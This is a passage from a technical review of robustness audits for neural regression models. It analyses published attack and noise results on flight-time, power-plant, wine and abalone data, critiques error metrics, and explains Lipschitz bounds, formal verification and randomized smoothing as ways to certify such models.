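| Data | δ | Clean error | Error with noise | Attacked error | Shift with noise | Shift under attack |
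|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.1 | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0103 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 |
| Power plant | 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 0.0142 | 0.0025 | 0.0080 |
| Red wine | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Red wine | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Abalone | 0.05 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Abalone | 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Flights | 0.1 | 0.0092 | 0.0096 | 0.0209 | 0.0026 | 0.0118 |
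| Flights | 0.2 | 0.0092 | 0.0107 | 0.0325 | 0.0051 | 0.0240 |

At δ = 0.1, the attack more than doubled the mean error on the flight data, while noise with the same budget raised it by about 4%. The clean error and the shift caused by the attack add up to 0.0210, almost exactly the attacked error of 0.0209, so the attack moved nearly every estimate away from the true flight time. The sums are similarly close to the attacked errors on the other data sets.

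Noise shifted the flight estimates by 0.0026 on average but raised the mean error by only 0.0004, because about half of the shifts were towards the true value. In a locally linear model, noise raises the expected error only on rows where the shift can exceed the clean error and move the estimate past the true value.

If the tangent approximation works well, doubling δ should roughly double the attacked shift. The shift doubled for the power plant and abalone and slightly more than doubled for the flights, but on wine it rose only from 0.12 to 0.21. The wine model's output may level off, but the wine results also failed an earlier check, with a larger average shift for eight inputs than for all eleven. Both results suggest that the one-step attack missed the worst change on some rows.

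### Why equal budgets are not comparable across norms

Gupta and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with p = 1 and p = ∞.

| p | Attacked error, δ = 0.1 | Attacked error, δ = 0.2 | Attacked shift, δ = 0.1 | Shift with binary noise, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0185 | 0.0281 | 0.0095 | 0.00072 |
| 2 | 0.0209 | 0.0325 | 0.0118 | 0.0027 |
| ∞ | 0.0311 | 0.0525 | 0.0220 | 0.0099 |

The model looks most vulnerable with p = ∞, but this follows from how the norms are defined, as long as a linear approximation of the model is accurate. For the same perturbation budget, the worst-case shifts in the prediction for p = 1, 2 and ∞ are then proportional to the gradient's largest absolute entry, its Euclidean length and the sum of its absolute entries, which never decrease in that order.

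A fairer comparison needs the number of input columns, which can be inferred from the noise results. With n columns, binary noise moves each column by δ/n when p = 1 and by δ/√n when p = 2, so the output of a locally linear model should shift √n times as much when p = 2. The published ratio is 0.0027/0.00072 = 3.75, and 3.75² is about 14. The ratio between p = ∞ and p = 2 should also be √n, and 14 is the only whole number that fits both ratios after allowing for rounding. The flight network therefore seems to have received each category as a single number, which gives 14 columns instead of the 49 that one-hot encoding would produce.

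With 14 columns, a p = ∞ perturbation at δ = 0.1 has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √14 ≈ 0.37. Its shift of 0.0220 is therefore 0.0059 per 0.1 of length, about half the figure for the p = 2 attack. This makes p = ∞ the least efficient of the three attacks per unit of length. Readers need to know p, the scaling and the number of columns to interpret a statement such as "the error triples at δ = 0.1".

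The same figures give a rough idea of how many inputs matter. Roy and colleagues define an effective number of sensitive inputs as

(s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where sᵢ is the size of the output's response to input i. The result is 1 if a single input matters and n if all matter equally. For one output, it equals the squared ratio of the p = ∞ shift to the p = 2 shift, so the flight model scores about (0.0220/0.0118)² = 3.5 out of 14. In the follow-up study, distance and the initial estimate had the most influence. A low number suggests that better checks on a few columns could remove much of the risk.

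The effective number does not measure how severe the risk is. Among the four heat-exchanger models, which have 102 inputs, it ranged from 1.0 to 32. The model with 1.0 was harder to attack than a model with 4.4 because its overall sensitivity was low. With three changed inputs and a 30% error threshold, the attack succeeded on 25.2% of cases for the first model and 94.5% for the second.

The choice of noise also matters more with p = ∞. At δ = 0.1, binary noise raised the mean flight error to 0.0130, compared with 0.0105 for Gaussian noise, because only binary noise changes every column by the full limit.

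### Problems with the percentage measure

The percentage measure makes harmless noise look damaging because it leaves out every row that improved. In an earlier example, the clean errors were 2 minutes, and noise raised them to 2.5 minutes on some rows and lowered them to 1.5 on others, so the mean stayed at 2. The percentage measure drops the rows at 1.5 and gives the others a value of 2 × 0.5/4.5 = 0.22.

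The published results show the same effect. The table uses Gaussian noise and the smaller budget for each data set.

| Data | Change in mean error, noise | Change in mean error, attack | Percentage measure, noise | Percentage measure, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | +2% | +61% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Red wine | −2% | +23% | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Abalone | 0% | +21% | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Flights | +4% | +127% | 0.45 | 0.96 |

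On the wine data, noise slightly lowered the mean error but still scored 0.34, not far below the attack's 0.41. The study does not give the number of rows behind each average. Noise and the attack increase the error on different rows, so the two scores in each pair are averages over different groups of rows.

The measure also exaggerates changes in tiny errors. A row whose error rises from 0.001 to 0.010 minutes, a change of about half a second, scores 1.64, while one whose error rises from 5 to 14 minutes scores only 0.95. If the clean error is exactly zero, the row scores the maximum of 2 however small the attacked error is.

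This puts accurate models at a disadvantage. Suppose an attack shifts two models' estimates by half a minute. The first model's error rises from 0.5 minutes on clean data to 1.0 under attack, giving a score of 0.67. The second model's error rises from 2 minutes to 2.5, giving a score of 0.22. The second model looks three times as robust even though its error under attack is two and a half times as large.

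The score has the opposite problem with large errors, because it levels off as it approaches 2. When Gupta and colleagues doubled the p = 2 budget on the flight data, the rise in mean error doubled from 0.0117 to 0.0233, but the score rose only from 0.96 to 1.24. An auditor who wants a relative figure can divide the mean attacked error by the mean clean error. This ratio uses every row, and it is 2.3 and 3.5 for these two budgets.

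### Attacks compared with random noise

The ratio of the attacked shift to the noise shift is more informative because the √n rule for p = 2 predicts it. That rule uses the root-mean-square shift from noise, but the 2021 study averages absolute shifts, which are smaller, so the expected ratio is somewhat higher than √n. The table gives both, with abalone's one categorical input, sex, encoded as three columns.

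| Data | Columns | √n | Expected ratio of average shifts | Published ratio, smaller δ | Published ratio, larger δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Red wine | 11 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Abalone | 10 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 18 | 14 |
| Flights | 14 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

The flight results match the prediction closely. The wine ratio is too low and falls further at the larger budget, which again suggests a weak attack. The power-plant ratio is about a third too high, which is more than chance would explain with 1,900 test rows.

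Abalone is the real outlier. Rounding explains some of the difference between 18 and 14, because a shift printed as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025. But even a ratio of 14 is more than three times the expected one.

The ratio of the attacked shift to the noise shift is weak evidence that the abalone network is unusually vulnerable to attack but resistant to noise. Steep gradients cannot explain the ratio, because they increase both shifts in proportion. Strong curvature could explain it if the output changed sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest, but then the attacked shift would be unlikely to double so exactly when δ doubles.

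More likely, the noise was weaker than intended. Rescaling may have left the noise vector shorter than the attack vector, or the noise may not have been independent across columns. Abalone measurements are all sizes and weights of the same animal, so a model can give some of them large positive effects and others large negative ones. If the noise moved these columns together, its effects on the prediction would largely cancel out. The published results don't show whether the noise was too weak, but an auditor who sees such a ratio can run the noise code on a linear model, where the correct answer is known.

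### Converting the results to minutes and megawatts

An engineer cannot judge whether a flight-time error of 0.0209 is acceptable without knowing its unit. Gupta and colleagues do not say how they scaled their outputs, but the follow-up reports a mean clean error of 496 seconds for the flight model after standard training. If the two studies used the same network and the 2021 study divided flight times by a constant, an error of 0.0092 corresponds to 496 seconds and an error of 1 to about 15 hours, which is a plausible length for the longest flight in the data.

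| Flight result, p = 2 | Published error | Inferred error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0092 | 8.3 min |
| Gaussian noise, δ = 0.1 | 0.0096 | 8.6 min |
| Attack, δ = 0.1 | 0.0209 | 19 min |
| Attack, δ = 0.2 | 0.0325 | 29 min |

Reporting errors in minutes shows that the clean error matters as much as the attack. The specification for the flight-time estimator allowed overestimates of 4 minutes and underestimates of 8. A model with an average clean error of more than 8 minutes would exceed those limits on many flights even with unperturbed inputs. Its developers would need to improve its accuracy or find a use with a wider tolerance before they could learn much from a robustness audit.

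The power-plant results are harder to convert to megawatts because the answer depends on how Gupta and colleagues scaled the output. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Combined Cycle Power Plant* page lists outputs from 420.26 to 495.76 MW. If they divided by the maximum, as the follow-up does in its synthetic tests, the attack at δ = 0.1 raised the mean error from 3.2 to 5.1 MW. If they rescaled the range to 0–1, it rose from 0.5 to 0.8 MW. According to *Prediction of full load electrical power output*, such predictions help a plant maximise its profit from the available megawatt-hours, so this sixfold difference makes the financial cost of an error equally uncertain.

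### Limits of the published figures

The flight records are private, so nobody outside the project can check the flight conversion. The study also reports no spread over repeated training runs, so its results describe one network per data set. The flight attack's percentage score at δ = 0.1 is 0.96 in two tables and 0.91 in two others. One of those tables also gives 0.96 for an attack on the continuous inputs alone, so the figures may have been mixed up.

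More importantly, nearly all the published figures are averages. Gupta and colleagues plot histograms of the change in error, which show that noise reduced the error on some rows and increased it on others. They don't report percentiles, the maximum, or the share of rows beyond a tolerance. A mean attacked error of 19 minutes could mean that the predictions for nearly all flights are about 19 minutes off, or that those for a small group are hours off. Because the attack takes only one step, its figures are also lower bounds on the worst case.

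Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, leave the same gap. They attacked a linear model that predicts signal loss in a simulated 5G network, and the mean squared error rose from 38.5 to 51.4. If the increase was spread evenly across the rows, a typical error rose from 6.2 to 7.2 decibels. If it all fell on 1% of the rows, those rows were wrong by about 36 decibels.

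Theoretical work usually uses averages too. Peng and Yang find the worst squared error within the budget around each input and average it over inputs. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) generalises this measure from squares to other powers and notes that alternative measures emphasise different aspects of the problem. Squaring gives more weight to large errors, so one error of 10 minutes counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 minute. An engineer still can't tell from the average how many flights exceeded the tolerance.

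Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, also attacked a network trained on wine data. The network's root-mean-square error rose from 0.75 to more than 15, while the mean error in the 2021 study rose from 0.47 to 0.58. But the 2025 study attacked a different type of network and used a p = 2 budget of 2, which is 20 times larger than in the 2021 study. It also reported root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight. If the errors are in quality points, an error of 15 exceeds the full width of the 0-to-10 scale, so limiting the output to valid scores would have prevented it.

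Arce and colleagues' results also show why the final error figure should not rest on a single attack. A one-step attack gave a root-mean-square error of 15.3, and a 50-step attack gave 15.2. A combined attack, which spent half of its 50 steps trying to make the model's predictions more uncertain, gave 22.5. Either the simpler attacks missed much more damaging perturbations, or the combined attack changed the inputs by more than the stated budget allowed.

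### Metrics an engineer can act on

An audit report should instead give errors in physical units and compare them with the tolerance. The table shows ten invented flights attacked at δ = 1, starting with the Paris–Rome flight. Errors are in minutes, and positive values are overestimates. The limits are again 4 minutes for overestimates and 8 for underestimates. The smallest failing δ is calculated by treating the model as linear near each row.

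| Flight | Length | Clean error | Highest error | Lowest error | Smallest failing δ | Percentage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | −2.0 | −0.1 | −3.9 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Short | +0.5 | +2.0 | −1.0 | 2.3 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Short | +1.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Short | −1.0 | +0.6 | −2.6 | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| 5 | Short | +2.2 | +3.8 | +0.6 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 6 | Short | −3.0 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 3.3 | 0.40 |
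| 7 | Long | +1.5 | **+5.0** | −2.0 | 0.7 | 1.08 |
| 8 | Long | −4.0 | −1.0 | −7.0 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| 9 | Long | +0.5 | +3.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 1.43 |
| 10 | Long | +3.0 | **+7.0** | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The mean error rises from 1.9 to 4.2 minutes under attack, but it doesn't show how many flights fail. Flights 7 and 10 fail, so the exceedance rate rises from zero on clean data to 20%. The percentage measure doesn't help identify these failures, because it is highest for flights 9 and 2, which stay within the limits, and below average for flight 10, the worst failure.

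**Exceedance rate** is the metric to compare with the pass criterion. If the auditor has run several attacks, each row should keep its worst result from any of them. AURORA's worst-case score uses only the most effective attack for each objective, so it can miss rows that only a weaker attack breaks. In slides on verifying surrogate networks, Ducoffe (2024) puts the "stability accuracy" of current models at only about 40% and treats it separately from their regression performance.

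The exceedance rate under random noise should be reported beside the rate under attack. Roy and colleagues tried random noise 50 times on each test case. For the most vulnerable heat-exchanger model, with three changed inputs and a 30% threshold, the exceedance rate was 1.0% under noise and 94.5% under attack. Comparing these rates shows the difference between random and deliberate changes far more clearly than the percentage measure does.

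An exceedance rate also needs a confidence interval, because the test rows are a sample. Roy and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that also works near 0% and 100%. For the 94.5% success rate on 310 cases, it runs from 91.4% to 96.5%. The flight specification allows 20 of 20,000 flights to fail, or 0.1%. If 14 fail, the rate is 0.07%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.04% to 0.12%, so the true rate could be above the limit. To keep the whole interval below 0.1%, the auditor could accept at most 11 failures. The specification should state whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the whole interval.

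**High percentiles and the maximum.** These metrics show how far errors go beyond the limit, which the exceedance rate does not. When limits differ, the auditor can first express each error as a percentage of the limit in its direction. The predictions for flights 10 and 8 are both wrong by 7 minutes, but that is 7/4 = 175% of the limit for flight 10 and only 7/8 ≈ 88% for flight 8. In an audit of 20,000 flights, the 99.9th percentile of these percentages is roughly the 20th-largest value, and it is at or below 100% if the model meets the 0.1% criterion. The maximum matters most when one error could cause an accident, but it depends on a single row and tends to grow as the auditor tests more rows.

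**Signed error.** Flights 8 and 10 also show why the sign has to survive into the report. In engine maintenance, where *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes overestimating remaining life as a catastrophic safety risk, researchers often use a score from NASA that penalises overestimates more. *FedCMAPSS* (2026), a benchmark for remaining-life models, gives the formula for an estimate that is Δ operating cycles too high or too low:

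exp(Δ/10) − 1 for overestimates

exp(−Δ/13) − 1 for underestimates, where Δ is negative

An overestimate of 20 cycles scores 6.4, while an underestimate of 20 cycles scores 3.7. The penalty grows exponentially, so an overestimate of 100 cycles scores about 22,000, roughly as much as 3,400 engines overestimated by 20 cycles each. The total over all engines can therefore come mostly from a single bad row, especially under attack.

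A plot of individual errors is easier to interpret. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) plots the signed error for each of 100 test engines, so the dangerous overestimates stand out from the more common underestimates. The errors were measured on clean data, but an auditor could draw the same plot with each engine's highest and lowest error under attack.

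**Smallest failing budget.** Flight 5 would fail at δ = 1.1, so it has almost no margin. Flight 6 has a larger clean error but would not fail until δ = 3.3. The low percentiles of this metric are more useful than its average, because the rows with the least margin fail first. For rows that pass, the auditor should confirm the linear estimate with a search at larger budgets.

**Results by operating regime.** Both failures in the table are long flights, so the exceedance rate is 50% for long flights and zero for short ones. In a large test set, the overall rate can hide such a difference. Suppose only 400 of the 20,000 flights are long and 16 of them fail, while every short flight passes. The overall rate is 0.08%, which meets the criterion, but 4% of long flights exceed the tolerance. The auditor should choose the regimes before the attack, because a search through many groupings afterwards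 will usually turn up a bad one by chance. Each regime should include enough rows for a useful confidence interval.

Models with several outputs need a separate result for each output. In successful attacks on the heat-exchanger models at the 30% threshold, the relative error was 53 to 73% for pressure but 15 to 49% for the sideways velocities. An overall error would understate the problem for an engineer who relies on the pressure predictions.

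## Proving limits on what the attacks may have missed

When an attack finds no failure, a stronger attack might still find one. A proof approaches the worst case from the other side, by giving a number that no allowed perturbation can exceed. For every row, the results come in this order:

damage found by attack ≤ true worst case ≤ proven limit

Suppose an attack shifts a model's output by 0.7, a proof shows that no allowed perturbation can shift it by more than 2.1, and the tolerance is 1.0. The worst case could be 0.8, which would pass, or 1.8, which would fail, so the audit is undecided. A stronger attack that shifted the output by 1.1 would show that the model fails, and a tighter proof that lowered the limit to 0.9 would show that it passes. Either result would settle the audit, even though the exact worst case would still be unknown.

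Undecided rows can make an audit inconclusive. Suppose that attacks break 14 of the 20,000 flights in the specification, proofs clear 19,960, and 26 remain undecided. The exceedance rate is then between 0.07% and 0.20%, a range that includes the limit of 0.1%. The limit allows 20 failures, so the auditor must clear at least 20 of the 26 to show that the model meets it.

Most proofs bound how far a perturbation can shift the model's output, and the auditor adds the clean error to bound the error under attack. If the model overestimates a flight by 3 minutes and no perturbation can shift the estimate by more than 0.8 minutes, the error stays between 2.2 and 3.8 minutes, within the 4-minute limit.

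### Lipschitz limits

A Lipschitz constant of a model T is a number θ for which

|T(x + e) − T(x)| ≤ θ‖e‖

at every row x and for every perturbation e. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as a measure of worst-case sensitivity to small input changes. If the inputs are scaled and the budget is δ, the output can never shift by more than θδ. A constant of 21 and a budget of 0.1 would give the limit of 2.1 in the example above.

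With Euclidean length, the smallest valid θ is the maximum length of the gradient over all inputs. The one-step attack uses the gradient at a single row, so the two calculations can give very different numbers for the same model.

Finding the smallest θ exactly is NP-hard, but an upper limit is easy to calculate. The constants each layer adds cancel in the difference between two rows, and replacing negatives with zero never moves two values further apart. Only the weight matrices can increase the distance between two rows, each by at most a factor of its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector. The product of these norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

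The product of the norms is often far above the true constant. For example, suppose a network has one input u and two hidden units, max(0, u) and max(0, −u), and outputs their sum. The output is |u|, so the true constant is 1. The weight matrices are (1, −1), as a column, and (1, 1). Each has norm √2, so the product is 2. It is too high because the calculation assumes that both units pass on their full signal at once, when one of them is always zero. This overestimate multiplies with depth. Ten such hidden layers in a row still compute |u|, but the product of their norms is 1,024.

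Checking every combination of active and inactive units would give a tighter limit, but the flight-time network has 300 hidden units and so about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check.

### The semidefinite method

LipSDP, a method Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets a tighter limit without listing the combinations. It uses the fact that when a unit's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more than the input did.

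In the small network, let u change by d, and let the outputs of the two hidden units change by a and b. Then a lies between 0 and d, so a(d − a) cannot be negative. The other unit's input changes by −d, so b(−d − b) cannot be negative either. The following equation holds for any a, b and d:

d² − (a + b)² = 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b) + (d − a + b)²

No term on the right can be negative, so (a + b)² is at most d². The output therefore never changes by more than the input does. This proves a constant of 1, which is the exact value.

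For a real network, software must find suitable multipliers, like the two 2s in this equation, for hundreds of units at once. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. That condition guarantees that the leftover term, here (d − a + b)², is never negative. The solver returns the smallest constant it can prove this way.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a variant that compares pairs of units, but it wrongly assumes that the difference between two units' output changes is never larger than the difference between their input changes. Suppose one unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and the other's rises from −2 to −1. The input changes are equal, but the first unit's output rises by 1 while the second's stays at zero. Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample in 2022. A figure from this variant may be lower than the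 true constant, so an auditor can't use it as a proof. LipSDP-Neuron, the version with a single multiplier for each unit, does not make this assumption.

Other published estimates can also be too low. SeqLip, for example, searches the combinations of active units greedily and may miss the worst one. A simple check is to calculate the gradient's length at every test row, because the supposed limit is wrong if any length exceeds it.

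LipSDP works only with Euclidean distance. If three inputs can each change by up to δ (a p = ∞ budget), the corners of the allowed set are √3 × δ from the original row, so the auditor has to multiply θδ by about 1.7.

### Partial constants and the Lipschitz star

In their 2022 follow-up, Gupta and colleagues calculate partial Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the output can change when only chosen inputs vary. Unlike a single constant for the whole model, these show which inputs make it sensitive. The method gives the chosen inputs a weight of 1 and the others a weight ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 1 the result is the ordinary constant, and as ε approaches 0 the other inputs become fixed. Adding an input to the chosen group cannot lower the constant.

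The Lipschitz star displays these constants on a radar chart with one branch per input. For ε = 1, every branch has the same length, so the chart is a regular polygon. Smaller values of ε give curves further in that never cross. An input whose branch stays long when ε is close to zero can strongly change the output by itself.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on a function of three inputs whose true constants they could calculate. The published values fit the function x₁ + 100x₂ + x₃², though the signs of its terms could differ, with each input between −50 and 50. Its gradient is (1, 100, 2x₃), which reaches its maximum length of √(1² + 100² + 100²) = 141.4 at x₃ = ±50. Gupta and colleagues trained one network normally and another with limits on the norm of each layer. Both networks had two hidden layers of 30 units, and the training and test data together held 5,000 points.

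| Inputs that may vary | True constant | Normal training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 133.9 | 6.75 |
| x₂ | 100 | 211.7 | 76.3 |
| x₃ | 100 | 299.7 | 136.0 |
| All three | 141.4 | 315.3 | 141.2 |

The limit for the normally trained network is more than twice the true constant. The contrast is greatest for x₁, which hardly affects the true function but might move the network's output by up to 133.9 per unit. These figures are upper limits, so some of the excess may come from the calculation rather than the network.

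The constrained network's 141.2 is less impressive than it looks, because Gupta and colleagues adjusted the constraint to bring it close to the true value. The normalised mean absolute error also rose, from 0.005 to 0.009. The limit of 76.3 for x₂ proves that the network responds too weakly to that input, since the correct response is 100. Lowering the Lipschitz constant is desirable only until it reaches the sensitivity of the quantity that the model predicts.

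In the flight-time network, distance and the initial estimate of time en route had the largest values in the star. The partial constant for the initial estimate was close to the constant for all inputs together, so changing that column alone could do most of the possible damage. Gupta and colleagues suggest that distance matters because separation rules stop aircraft from flying faster to make up for a longer route. The longitudes of the two airports also had noticeable effects, but an audit that keeps airports fixed can ignore them.

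The study also scores how much more effect two inputs have when they are changed together. Distance and the initial estimate scored 0.03, where 0 means no added effect, so changing both had barely more effect than changing only the more sensitive one within the same Euclidean budget.

Even the best possible constant leaves many rows undecided, because it has to allow for the steepest part of the model at every row. The largest shift among the ten invented flights attacked earlier was 4 minutes, for flight 10, so no valid limit on the shift for the whole model can be lower than that. With error limits of 4 minutes for overestimates and 8 for underestimates, a maximum shift of 4 minutes clears only flights with clean errors between −4 and 0 (flights 1, 4, 6 and 8). Flights 2, 3, 5 and 9 stay undecided, although the attack shifted them by at most 2.5 minutes. Clearing them requires a separate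 limit on the shift for each row.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses a solver to prove a statement about every point in a set. For an audit with p = ∞, the set is a box around the row x in which each free column stays within its own limits. The statement to prove is

|T(x′) − T(x)| ≤ τ for every x′ in the box

The auditor turns it into two queries, each describing a possible counterexample:

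- Does the box contain an x′ with T(x′) > T(x) + τ?
- Does the box contain an x′ with T(x′) < T(x) − τ?

If the solver shows that neither condition has a solution, the statement holds for every row in the box. If it finds a solution, the auditor can run the model on that row to confirm the failure. If it runs out of time, the statement remains undecided. To cover the attacked error for the Paris–Rome flight, which takes 110 minutes, the auditor would replace the two conditions with T(x′) > 114 and T(x′) < 102.

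The initial estimate depends on other columns through distance divided by speed, a formula that many solvers can't handle. Within the specification's limits for this flight, the recalculated estimate falls by at most 1.76 minutes and rises by at most 1.81, so the auditor can instead let it vary freely within that range. This larger set includes every consistent row and some inconsistent ones. A proof for the larger set is still valid, but a counterexample may be a row that could not occur, so the auditor has to check it.

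The simplest proofs pass ranges of values through the network. For example, suppose a network computes |u| as the sum of two hidden units, with u between −0.1 and 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.15. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 0.1, so this method can only show that the sum is at most 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance. The solver can then split the range at u = 0. In each half, one unit is zero, so the sum is at most 0.1 and the proof succeeds. Repeated splitting like this is called branch and bound.

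Linear bounds can avoid the split. Over this box, max(0, u) never exceeds the line (u + 0.1)/2, and max(0, −u) never exceeds (0.1 − u)/2. Adding the two lines cancels u and leaves an upper bound of 0.1. Unlike ranges, the lines preserve the fact that one unit falls as the other rises.

These calculations do not depend on the gradient at the original row. The one-step attack failed on the model max(0, 10u − 0.5) because its gradient at u = 0 is zero. For u between −0.1 and 0.1, 10u − 0.5 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so a range calculation gives a maximum output of 0.5, which is the true worst case.

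The mixed-integer programs used for decision trees also work for neural networks. *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (Ibn Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, 2024) explains an encoding that gives each ReLU unit a binary variable. Linear constraints make the unit's output equal its input when the variable is 1 and zero when it is 0.

A solver can also measure a row's margin. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), at Thales and KTH in Sweden, used a verifier called Marabou to find how far the inputs of a satellite fault-detection system can move before its output becomes unstable. Repeating the queries at different budgets gives the largest budget at which the solver can prove the row robust. The row's true margin lies between that budget and the smallest one at which an attack succeeds.

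### Proofs about a bearing's remaining life

The leading industrial demonstration on a regression model is ForMuLA, a project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. The project, which reported in April 2023, studied a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life (RUL) of mechanical bearings in aircraft. Maintenance staff on the ground would use the estimates. The project used formal methods to analyse the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and statistical methods to check the data.

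*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Cofer of Collins, uses different terms from most research on attacks. It uses "stability" for the response to small changes around known data points, which is what a robustness audit tests, and "robustness" for the response to inputs near the boundary of the operating domain. The project also checked monotonicity, which means that changing an input in one direction never moves the result the wrong way. For example, an auditor might require that an increase in measured wear never lengthens the estimated life.

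*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) explains how to make such proofs practical. A requirement such as stability should hold over the whole input space, but that space is too large for the tools. The team instead used local requirements, one around each point in the test data, and wrote them as linear constraints. Their procedure combines abstract interpretation, which calculates a set guaranteed to contain every possible output, with simulations that look for counterexamples. If the calculated set stays within the limits, the local requirement holds. If it doesn't, the requirement may still hold, because the set can include outputs the network never produces, but a counterexample would prove that it fails.

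Kirov and Rollini (2024) published a version of the problem in *Benchmark*, and the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) uses Collins networks of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings over time. The tests allow changes of 5% to 40% in only 2 to 16 inputs. Monotonicity tests use shifts of 5% to 20%, and others require the estimate to stay in an expected range when the inputs are within given ranges.

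There are therefore far fewer free inputs than sensor readings. Such proofs suit a fault in a few readings better than a calibration error that affects a sensor throughout the period. EASA concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger models and more inputs. Cofer similarly concluded in 2023 that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could meet even the strictest aviation requirements, but that complex networks could not yet.

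Cofer also reports that Collins used the solver Marabou on a Boeing network for avoiding aircraft collisions. Collins confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

### What current tools can handle

The VNN-COMP competition ranked seven tools in 2025, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The table lists some of the competition's problems that are closest to industrial tabular data, including several regression tasks.

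| Problem | Task | Inputs that matter | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 13,000 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 4 | 203,000 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Artificial networks with one numerical output | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million |
| NN4Sys | Database and video-streaming estimates | 1 to 308 | 33,000 to 37 million |
| ml4acopf | Settings for a power grid | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 |

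ACAS Xu is the best comparison for the flight-time estimator. Both networks have 300 hidden units, and the flight network has only about 8,900 parameters if it takes 14 columns. Early attempts to verify ACAS Xu took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. The 2025 competition set a limit of 116 seconds. If every one of the 20,000 flights took that long, one machine would need 27 days, but the work is easy to split between machines, and narrow boxes usually take less time. Verifying the flight-time estimator therefore looks feasible, although no published study has done it.

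A verifier can also report an incorrect proof. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards only 10 for a correct one. One of its problem sets, SoundnessBench, contains only networks with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary gradient attacks, so any reported proof probably reveals a bug. An auditor can similarly test a verifier on rows for which an attack has already found a counterexample.

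The strength of the guarantee also depends on the tool and its settings. SobolBox, which came seventh, can report that a property holds without proving it. NNV, another entrant, has a faster mode for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also invalidate a proof that assumes exact numbers, and PyRAT accounts for this. The organisers scheduled the seventh competition for July 24–25, 2026, in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

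### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a limit without analysing the network's structure. It replaces the model T with a smoothed model g, whose output is the average of T over many noisy copies of the row:

g(x) = average of T(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each scaled input. The noisy copies of neighbouring rows largely overlap, so their averages cannot differ too much.

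Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, published in July, calculate how much they can differ. Let C be the variance of T's outputs over the noisy copies, G the gradient of g, and R the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If only C is known, the output of g can shift by at most

√C × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

If the gradient is known too, the limit becomes

R‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

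The new first term is the shift that a straight line with slope G would produce. Such a line would also account for σ²‖G‖² of the variance, and only the rest adds to the limit.

For a linear model with a gradient of length 5 and σ = R = 0.1, the variance C is 0.1² × 5² = 0.25 and the true worst shift is 0.5. The formula without the gradient gives a limit of 0.5 × 1.31 = 0.66. In the formula with the gradient, the second term is zero and the limit is exactly 0.5. At R = 0.2, the true worst shift is 1.0. The formula without the gradient gives 3.66, and the formula with it gives 1.0.

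Zhang and Frank tested a refined version, which also uses the known range of outputs, on two image tasks with 100 images each. The table gives the average perturbation size for which each method could guarantee an output within the tolerance. The older method, α-smoothing, uses only how often noisy outputs fall inside an acceptable range.

| Task | Tolerance | α-smoothing | With the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
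| Angle of a rotated digit | 10° | 0.120 | 0.210 |
| Age from a photograph | 6 years | 0.817 | 2.152 |

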